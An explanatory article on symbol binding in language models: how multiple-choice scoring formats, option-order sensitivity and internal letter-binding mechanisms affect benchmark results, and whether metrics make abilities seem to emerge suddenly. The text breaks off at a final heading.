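# Multiple-choice symbol binding and apparent emergence in language models

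## What is symbol binding, and how was it first measured?

Much of what people report about the abilities of language models comes from multiple-choice tests. MMLU, one of the most common, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and a program can grade it. A model that takes such a test has to find the right answer and then name the letter beside it. Symbol binding is the ability to tie each option to its letter, so that the choice does not depend on the order of the options. Weaker models often lack this ability, so they can score at chance level, 25% with four options, even when they would get some of the questions right in another format. As the models in a family get larger, they can also seem to gain knowledge suddenly at the size where binding starts to work.

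Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) introduced the term "symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They began by criticizing how researchers had been putting test questions to models.

### Two formats for one question

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the text and the tokens before it. These probabilities don't by themselves determine an answer to a test question, so the tester has to decide which continuations to compare.

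The table shows a question about greenhouses from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It is written in the two usual formats, and its options could also be listed in other orders.

| | Cloze format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: Greenhouses are great for plants like … Answer: | Question: Greenhouses are great for plants like … A. Candles B. French beans C. Pizza D. Lollipops Answer: |
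| Continuations compared | "Candles", "French beans", "Pizza", "Lollipops" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Runs of the model | At least four | One |

In the cloze format, the prompt does not list the options, and the tester scores the text of each answer separately. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid format that lists the options without letters and scores their full texts, so a model can compare the options without having to produce a symbol.

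Cloze scoring looks simple until the answers differ in length. Suppose a model gives "Pizza", as a single token, a probability of 0.015. It gives "French" 0.02 and then "beans" 0.5, which makes 0.01 for the pair. On raw probability pizza wins, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from a research group that maintains testing software, sets out the usual corrections:

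- **By length.** The tester takes the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, which is the same as averaging the log probabilities. French beans now scores 0.1 against 0.015 and wins. But the result depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so two models that agree on the probability of every string can get different scores. EleutherAI's software divides by the number of bytes instead. Division by length can also overshoot and favour long answers.
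- **By unconditional probability.** The tester divides by the probability of the same answer after the bare word "Answer:". If pizza has 0.03 there and French beans 0.0005, the question has halved the probability of pizza and multiplied that of French beans by twenty. This removes a preference for common phrases, at the price of another run per option. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 on only a few test sets, OpenBookQA among them, and EleutherAI found no stated reason beyond the better scores.

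The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. Robinson and colleagues tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code. Without worked examples in the prompt, Codex scored 36.0% on OpenBookQA using raw probability, 47.0% with a correction for length and 63.2% with a correction for unconditional probability. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four categories, the order was reversed. With examples in the prompt, Codex scored 90.1% using raw probability and 26.4%, about chance level, with the unconditional correction.

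Robinson and colleagues had a deeper objection to cloze scoring that no correction fully resolves. It mixes up how probable a text is as an answer with how probable it is as English. If a question asks which of four lines comes from *Macbeth*, the right line may score lower because people seldom write that way today. The prompt also never shows the alternatives together. Listing the options in the prompt and having the model answer with a letter removes both problems and needs no normalisation, but it requires the model to have symbol binding.

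### Proportion of plurality agreement

Robinson and colleagues define symbol binding by a model's behaviour. A language model has it if it gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question whatever the order of the options, as people generally do. GPT-3 failed this test on a three-option version of the greenhouse question. When the options were listed as pizza, lollipops, French beans, its most probable letter was A. It was still A when the list was reversed, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

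The proportion of plurality agreement, or PPA, was proposed to compare models. Four options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The tester asks the question in all 24 and records the text of the option the model picks each time. PPA is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice. If it picks French beans in 18 of the 24, PPA is 75%. A test's PPA is the average over its questions.

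A model that always picks A has a PPA of 25%, because each option stands at A in six of the 24 orderings and so is picked six times. This is the lowest possible score, since 24 picks among four options must give at least one option six or more. Robinson and colleagues call 25% the random baseline, but independent random picks average about 36%, because some option usually gets more than six picks by chance. A PPA close to 25% therefore suggests a fixed preference for one letter more than it suggests guessing.

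PPA does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that wrongly picks lollipops in every ordering scores 100%. This is deliberate, because PPA is meant to measure consistency separately from knowledge, but it does not separate them completely. If a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a slight effect of order can change its choice and lower PPA, even when the model firmly binds each letter to its text. Low PPA can therefore come from poor binding or from uncertainty about the answer, and the later measurements have the same problem.

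### The results of 2022

Robinson and colleagues measured PPA for seven models on 100 randomly chosen OpenBookQA questions. The models ranged in size from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with 178 billion. The others were GPT-3, Codex, CodeParrot (a GPT-2 trained on code) and two sizes of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

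Codex and the larger InstructGPT model, Davinci, had a much higher PPA than the other models. GPT-3 scored about half as high. GPT-2, CodeParrot and the smaller InstructGPT model, Curie, all scored close to 25%. Worked examples in the prompt raised PPA for every model, most notably GPT-3.

Size alone does not explain this ranking. The gap between the two InstructGPT models suggests that size matters, but GPT-3 beat the larger Jurassic-1, and Codex and InstructGPT Davinci beat the GPT-3 model from which OpenAI had made them. Robinson and colleagues thought further training was essential. They also suggested, plausibly, that training on code might help because programs constantly use symbols to stand for items in lists and dictionaries. However, CodeParrot was also trained on code, and it did no better than GPT-2. The seven models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish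 what caused the ranking.

They then compared accuracy in the two formats on three tests, with five worked examples in the prompt. In StoryCloze, the model picks the better of two endings to a short story, so chance accuracy is 50%. RACE-m has four-option reading questions from middle-school exams.

| Test | Model | Cloze, raw | Cloze, by length | Cloze, unconditional | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
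| OpenBookQA | GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| | InstructGPT Davinci | 41.8 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| | Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze | GPT-3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 70.8 |
| | InstructGPT Davinci | 78.0 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| | Codex | 80.8 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | GPT-3 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 50.2 |
| | InstructGPT Davinci | 63.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 89.6 |
| | Codex | 63.4 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 89.2 |

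On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, InstructGPT Davinci is one point better than GPT-3 by the best cloze score and 36 points better when the models answer by letter. Someone who saw only the letter scores would conclude that instruction training had taught the model a great deal of science.

Those 36 points have more than one source. GPT-3 loses 16 points when the format changes from cloze to letters, which fits its low PPA. InstructGPT gains 19 from the same change, but binding can explain only part of that gain, because listing the options also lets the model compare them directly, which it can't do in the cloze format. The remaining point is the difference between the two models in the cloze format.

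For the main comparison, they ran Codex on 20 datasets. They favored the cloze format by using whichever scoring rule did best on each dataset's test questions. Answering by letter was still more accurate, by an average of 8.3 points with no worked examples, 12.2 with one, and 9.7 with as many as would fit in the prompt. The biggest gain was on Cosmos QA, a reading test, where accuracy was 38.1% with the cloze format and 82.4% with letters. They attributed this to the irregular spacing in that dataset's answers, which disturbs the probability of a text but has little effect on the probability of a letter.

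With the full set of examples, the cloze format scored higher on four datasets: AG News, PIQA, RiddleSense and Winogrande. The margin was under one point on AG News and more than seven points on RiddleSense. Answers in AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande tend to be very short, often one word, so cloze scoring behaves much like letter scoring. PIQA's questions are about everyday physical tasks and read naturally as sentences to complete.

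To check the explanation about wording, they corrupted the answer texts on the three tests in the table above. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case lowered average cloze accuracy by 12.4 points and average letter accuracy by 1.3. Putting stray spaces in and around words lowered them by 10.3 and 0.5 points. This is good evidence that cloze scores depend heavily on surface form.

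To check Codex's own binding, the researchers also moved the correct answer of every question to a different letter. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, with examples, stayed at 87.0%, but on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it fell from 47.3% to 41.6%. Some drop is natural where an option refers to the others by letter ("both B and D are correct"). Even so, the order of the options probably had some effect on Codex's answers.

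They concluded that the cloze format had led researchers to underestimate capable models. When it answered with letters, Codex set new records on nine of the datasets without any task-specific training. They said only that model size "could be an important factor", in line with a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues on emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They did not argue that such emergence is an artefact of how researchers test models.

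### Order sensitivity after 2022

The strongest models still had problems with option order, despite high PPA on science questions. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found that both GPT-4 and a later InstructGPT model were notably sensitive to order on several tests, including professional law and abstract algebra.

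Small open models did much worse. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested 26 such models, with roughly one to seven billion parameters, on 885 statements that included facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In each prompt, they used one of five wordings to ask whether a statement was true, and offered the options "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". They also gave eight worked examples to base models, which have had no instruction training.

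For 17 of the 26 models, the probabilities of the four letters added up to almost zero. Letter scoring still returns an answer, since one of the four probabilities is always the largest, so the problem wouldn't show up in the reported results. When Khatun and Brown let the models write freely, 13 of the 26 answered "A" nearly every time. Shuffling the options showed that 11 of those 13 were following the letter rather than the word "Yes". Only five models were unaffected by option order under both ways of reading the answer, and only two, both versions of Mistral 7B, passed all the tests.

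Their criterion was looser than PPA. It required only that the overall mix of answers stay the same after shuffling, which can happen even when a model changes many individual answers. But the models failed so badly that they could hardly pass a stricter test.

Models can make a different error when they write out their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 responses from eight models of up to eight billion parameters. One category of invalid response paired a letter with another option's text, such as "C. bank" where bank is option B. Letter probabilities also predicted the written answers poorly unless the prompt fixed the answer's format. Their agreement with the human readers, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 94.1 with a fixed format and 74.7 without one.

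Later researchers have mostly measured how often models change their answers when the options are reordered. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) reports the share of questions on which a model made the same choice in all six orders of three options. This share was 90% for Llama3-70b and 49.4% for Yi-34b. Answers were more consistent on questions the models got right, as one would expect if indecision causes some of the changes.

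Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the answer options so that each appeared under every letter once, and counted a question as flipped if the model's choice of text ever changed. On 1,140 MMLU questions, the flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of grade-school science questions, the rates were 6%, 8%, 14% and 30%, in the same order. Both tests use the same letters, so the difference in flip rates must come largely from the questions.

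They also measured how unevenly a model's accuracy is spread over the letters, which can change without the flip rate changing much. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the unevenness on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its answers to 53% of the questions still flipped. The model had largely lost its preference for particular positions, but its answers were about as unstable as before.

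Researchers can partly separate a model's indecision from its sensitivity to the order of the options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 12B is uncertain on 7% of questions with 2 options and 29% with 20. Qwen3-8B is uncertain about as often, but when it is uncertain, shuffling the options changes more of its answers, so the two models differ in their response to order itself.

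### Where current models stand

Larger recent models do much better. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to A in every MMLU question, then to B, C and D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy on its best and worst letters.

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
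|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces the bias. The smallest model is much more biased than the others, but when models answer directly, the gap doesn't shrink consistently with size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a smaller gap than the 235-billion-parameter one. Reasoning before answering reduces the bias more reliably. Worked examples, which raised PPA for every model in 2022, made the bias much worse in Qwen3-1.7B, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. The models also show less bias in English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

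In some tests, the order of the options now barely affects models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the five options on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%. Models that score this close to 100% can rarely be undecided between options, so this is an easy test of binding for them.

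Two small models in the same experiment, with seven and eight billion parameters, switched between right and wrong answers on 25–30% of the questions, about equally often in each direction. The order of the options may not be the cause, because when the models were given the same question five times, they gave the same answer all five times less than half the time.

Smaller models on harder tests remain sensitive to option order. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, shuffling the options changed between 31.4% and 54.9% of the answers given by the small, specially trained decision models in *Consider, Then Choose*. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models score best on the same test when the options are in their published order.

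Anyone who wants to track a model's progress during training therefore has to choose a test format. Qian and colleagues compared formats on 26 two-billion-parameter models early in training, looking for scores that rose steadily, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The cloze format met these criteria better than letters at that size. On three models with seven billion parameters or more, letters became increasingly competitive.

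## How does a model tie an answer to a letter, and when does it learn to?

PPA and flip rates describe only the answers a model gives. To find out how the model ties an option to its letter, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the final token's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

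### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models. They first scored models of three sizes on MMLU, once by the letter of the answer and once by its text.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
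| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than chance when scored on the text of the answers but not when scored on their letters, which suggests that it had some of the knowledge but could not bind an answer to its letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which option corresponds to "concent", where "concent" is one of the four options. Only the largest model beat chance on these questions. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to find the right one.

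In the largest model, 45 components accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter's score. They were 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend mostly to the letter beside the right option at the end of the prompt and raise that letter's score. They depend on other heads to bring information from the right option's text to the end of the prompt.

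The correct letter heads still have to match that information to a letter. They could use position, pairing the second option with the second label, whatever that label is. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the signals these heads use for matching to three dimensions without loss. If those dimensions encoded only position, they should work with any labels. With random capitals in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With digits, Chinchilla did badly even without compression. The heads therefore seem to use both position and something specific to the familiar letters.

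### Swapping hidden states in Olmo

Chinchilla is a closed model, and that study used mainly one test. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied open models from the Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the best continuation of a passage) and a test of their own, Colors. A Colors question reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and offers yellow and three other colours. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to give the matching letter.

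Every model could copy the colour word with 100% accuracy when the prompt had no options, so the format must be why some of them failed to give its letter. Most of the others were nearly perfect on Colors but much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those tests come mainly from the questions.

The researchers took the best model from each family and looked for the layers that decide the letter. For Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the procedure was as follows:

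1. Run the model on a question whose right answer is at A, and keep the question only if the model answers A.
2. Move the right answer to B, run the model again, and check that it now answers B. Save the last token's hidden state after every layer.
3. Run the first prompt once more, but after one chosen layer replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one. Record the scores of the four letters.
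4. Repeat step 3 for each layer.

On Colors, replacing the state changed the answer from A to B only from layer 24 on. The same layer was decisive on HellaSwag, with a small contribution from the two layers before it, even though HellaSwag is much harder for Olmo. The researchers patched attention heads one at a time and traced the effect at layer 24 to a single head.

They also applied the model's final output step to the hidden state after each layer, which shows what scores the letters would get if the model stopped there. The letters' scores rose mostly after layers 26 and 29, so the model takes a few layers to turn its choice into a high score for a letter. The MLPs raised all four scores about equally. Attention put the right letter ahead, and in any one layer only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably.

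In a further test, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right answer in place and changed only the labels, from letters to digits. The decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

### Position first, letter later

Both studies focused on the end of the prompt, where the model produces the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined earlier tokens, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a hidden state. Their questions came from ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions, and from a version of Colors that says "this object" instead of corn or bananas, so that a model can't answer from memory.

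In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last option, before the word "Answer". The letters were then shuffled, with the option texts left in place, to test whether the probe was detecting a position or a letter. Just after the last option, the probe still predicted the right position, but its accuracy for the new letter fell sharply. Close to the answer, the pattern reversed. This is consistent with the model first selecting an option by its position and later looking up the letter, possibly with the "correct letter" heads that Lieberum and colleagues found.

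A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also patched the hidden states. Replacing the signal for the winning option had almost no effect on the answer when they did it just after the last option, but a very large effect at the bracket immediately before the letter. Another probe, applied at the end of each option, could detect whether that option was correct. Moving this signal to a different option closed 75–87% of the gap in the relevant letter's score in Llama, and 38–45% in Qwen. The correctness signals for individual options therefore influence the letter, while the signal for the overall winner after the last option may be a by-product.

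The evidence covers two small models and one prompt layout. The order of events can't be the same in every layout, because a model can't choose an answer while it reads the options if the question comes after them.

Models also seem to use position outside multiple-choice tests. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", and measured how the hidden state changes when the question moves from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the hidden state for a new list with different names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at the intended position in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

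### What happens with unusual symbols

The choice of labels affects how a model binds an answer to a symbol, so binding isn't purely a matter of position. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo 7B Instruct gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched abruptly to the right symbol at layer 29, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23. With the more common labels 1 to 4, Olmo's probabilities for A to D stayed negligible.

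This extra step could explain why some models do worse with unfamiliar labels. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, measured the drop in accuracy on MMLU and two sets of RACE reading questions. Changing only the symbols shifted accuracy by about 10 points on average. The table gives the results for RACE's middle-school questions, which include the largest gap.

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
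|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

Roman numerals account for much of the average gap. Without them, Mistral's gap shrinks from 25.9 points to 1.3, and Llama 3's from 12.8 to 1.7. Llama 2 7B is sensitive to the other symbols too. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may confuse "i" with the pronoun, which would make the gap partly a problem of reading the label.

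They then patched individual heads in Llama 2 7B, using pairs of prompts that differed only in their symbols. A small number of heads, almost all between layers 15 and 25, had a sizeable effect, and the two strongest attended almost entirely to the option symbols. Switching off the 32 most influential heads raised MMLU accuracy with Roman numerals from 25.5% to 32.5%, but lowered it with A–D from 36.5% to 34.5%. Adjusting the heads' outputs instead raised accuracy to 35.9% with Roman numerals and 38.1% with A–D. This is causal evidence that these heads contribute to the bias, although the drop with A–D suggests they also help the model answer correctly.

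### Training a model to bind better

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, tried to improve binding directly. They started from the problem that after ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task, a model's score could still depend on which letter marked the right answer. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to answer MMLU questions by letter, scored 54.6%. Its score rose to 65.7% when they moved every right answer to A and fell to 45.6% when they moved every right answer to B.

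The method trains the model to produce the option's text along with its letter, giving the letter extra weight. It also trains the model to give a low probability to false pairs, such as "B" followed by the text of a wrong option. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on letters alone. Bias is the average number of points by which accuracy changes when all the right answers move to one letter. CommonsenseQA has five options per question.

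| Model and test | Bias | PPA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 7.7 → 2.7 | 78.9 → 80.8 | 54.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 3.8 → 3.0 | 80.5 → 81.0 | 59.2 → 60.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, CommonsenseQA | 1.3 → 1.3 | 93.1 → 93.0 | 79.8 → 79.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, CommonsenseQA | 2.8 → 0.9 | 92.5 → 93.5 | 81.5 → 82.2 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that stronger binding makes models more reliable. Their clearest result is that the 7B model's bias on MMLU fell by about two-thirds. PPA rose by less than two points in the same experiment, so the method may have reduced a preference for certain letters more than it improved binding. The false pairs matter, since adding the option's text without them made the 13B model more biased on MMLU (5.6 against 3.8). Bias also fell considerably without any special method when the researchers drew their fine-tuning examples from all possible orderings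 of the options.

Accuracy hardly changed. These models could already bind answers to letters fairly well after ordinary fine-tuning, and better binding doesn't help when a model doesn't have the right answer.

### When binding appears during training

Lieberum and colleagues doubted that binding needs a very large model, though the Chinchilla results could suggest it. They thought that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, and that the task is not especially hard for a neural network. Results from later small models support this explanation. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, models of about that size often struggle with lettered questions, but longer training helps. Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which had relatively little pretraining, improved a great deal on the format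 during instruction tuning. Models trained on more than ten trillion tokens improved little or not at all at that stage, because they could already handle the format.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions (checkpoints) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model from a single training run on the Colors task, with three worked examples. Accuracy was close to chance after 80,000 of about 652,000 training steps and close to 100% after 100,000. Some checkpoints that did well on Colors still did poorly on harder tests. A model can therefore learn to bind answers to letters quite abruptly, with no change in its size and without a matching gain in knowledge.

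This result comes from one model with a limited number of checkpoints, and measuring accuracy may make the change look more sudden than it was. Accuracy measures only whether the right letter has the highest score, so a small but consistent lead over the other letters is enough for 100%. The lead was small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and it kept growing for the rest of the run. Even the finished model had small leads on harder tests, including on questions it got right.

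Part of the mechanism may also form before accuracy rises. Zhou studied checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a later model, and found that by 42 billion tokens of training, its hidden states already represented facts according to their order in the prompt, though the model could not yet reliably answer questions about them. Zhou's task has no lettered options, so this is only indirect evidence about binding.

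A model that has learned a format may still not give the same answer in it as in other formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in another, it could not yet retrieve the fact in the second format. Facts that the model first learned to produce in its own words generally carried over to the other formats, including multiple choice. The reverse was less common, so a model that can pick the right option may still be unable to state the answer in its own words.

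## How can the choice of metric make an ability seem to appear suddenly?

In the Olmo training run that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, accuracy on Colors jumped, while the correct letter's lead over the others grew gradually. The same outputs can therefore show a sudden or gradual change, depending on the metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score. Researchers disagree about how far this explains the jumps they see between small and large models.

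### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' results. They plot performance against pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a model's main training. For an emergent ability, performance stays near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance.

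One example from Wei and colleagues is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Another is MMLU, where GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The researchers thought this could mean that a model needs that scale to answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

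"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also examined whether the metric could make abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, larger models gave the right answers more probability even while their accuracy was still at chance. But the paper argues that the metric is at best part of the explanation. A metric that gives no credit for partly correct answers could hide progress on long answers, yet many of the tasks where abilities seem to emerge only require the model to choose an option.

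### Getting several tokens right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave the metric a much larger role. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the fact that a model's loss on ordinary text usually falls smoothly as models get larger. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters, they assume:

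- loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows
- probability of getting one token right: p = exp(−loss)
- probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right ≈ p^L
- expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

With a five-token answer, the last two work out as follows.

| p | All five tokens right (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
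| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step removes half a wrong token on average. Accuracy rises by only 5 points in the first step but by 26 in the last, although nothing unusual happens to the model in the last step.

The curve in the table is steep but has no break, and it looks more like a jump when few models are plotted. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next. If p is 0.6 for one model and 0.9 for the next one up, accuracy goes straight from 8% to 59%. Small test sets add to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 3% will get every question wrong on a 20-question test more than half the time, and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

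The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. If a model's errors tend to cluster in the same answers, accuracy will be higher than p^L and will rise less steeply.

### Why a single choice can jump

In a lettered test the model gives only one token, so the jump has to come from a threshold rather than from multiplying probabilities across tokens. The multiple choice grade metric gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a slight shift in probability between two options can change a question's score from 0 to 1.

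The Brier score has no such threshold. It takes the difference between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), squares it, and adds up the squares. A perfect answer scores 0, and the worst possible answer scores 2. Here are two invented models answering the same four-option question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.28 | 0.31 |
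| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice grade | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This accounts for a jump on one question, but a test score is an average over hundreds. If the correct options became the most probable at many different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. It jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same size. In Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematical model, all questions cross together because each has the same probability of a right answer at a given size. Real questions differ in difficulty, so something else must make them cross at about the same size. Symbol binding is one possible explanation, since every lettered question depends on it.

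*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone calls a jump emergent. They include using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 and InstructGPT models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by accuracy, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

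In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the graph for the larger test sets has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise in accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Both points are fair, and the rise is large. But the definition of emergence also requires the rise to be unpredictable, and a steep curve can be predictable if you know its formula.

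The second test used published results. Jason Wei had hand-labelled the BIG-Bench tasks on which a model family showed an emergent ability. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match, which gives credit only if the output is identical to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps should have appeared under other metrics too, because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. The 92% figure would mean little if nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics.

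They also searched for jumps with an emergence score, which is roughly the range of a model family's results divided by the typical step from one model to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed a possible emergent ability. Berti and colleagues think the cutoff score of 100 was too strict. A family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

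The third test is the closest to lettered questions. BIG-Bench includes the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA showed an emergent ability under the multiple choice grade metric, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

Finally, they created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. As they made small image-compressing networks larger, the average error in the reconstructed images fell smoothly. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

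### The outputs stay the same

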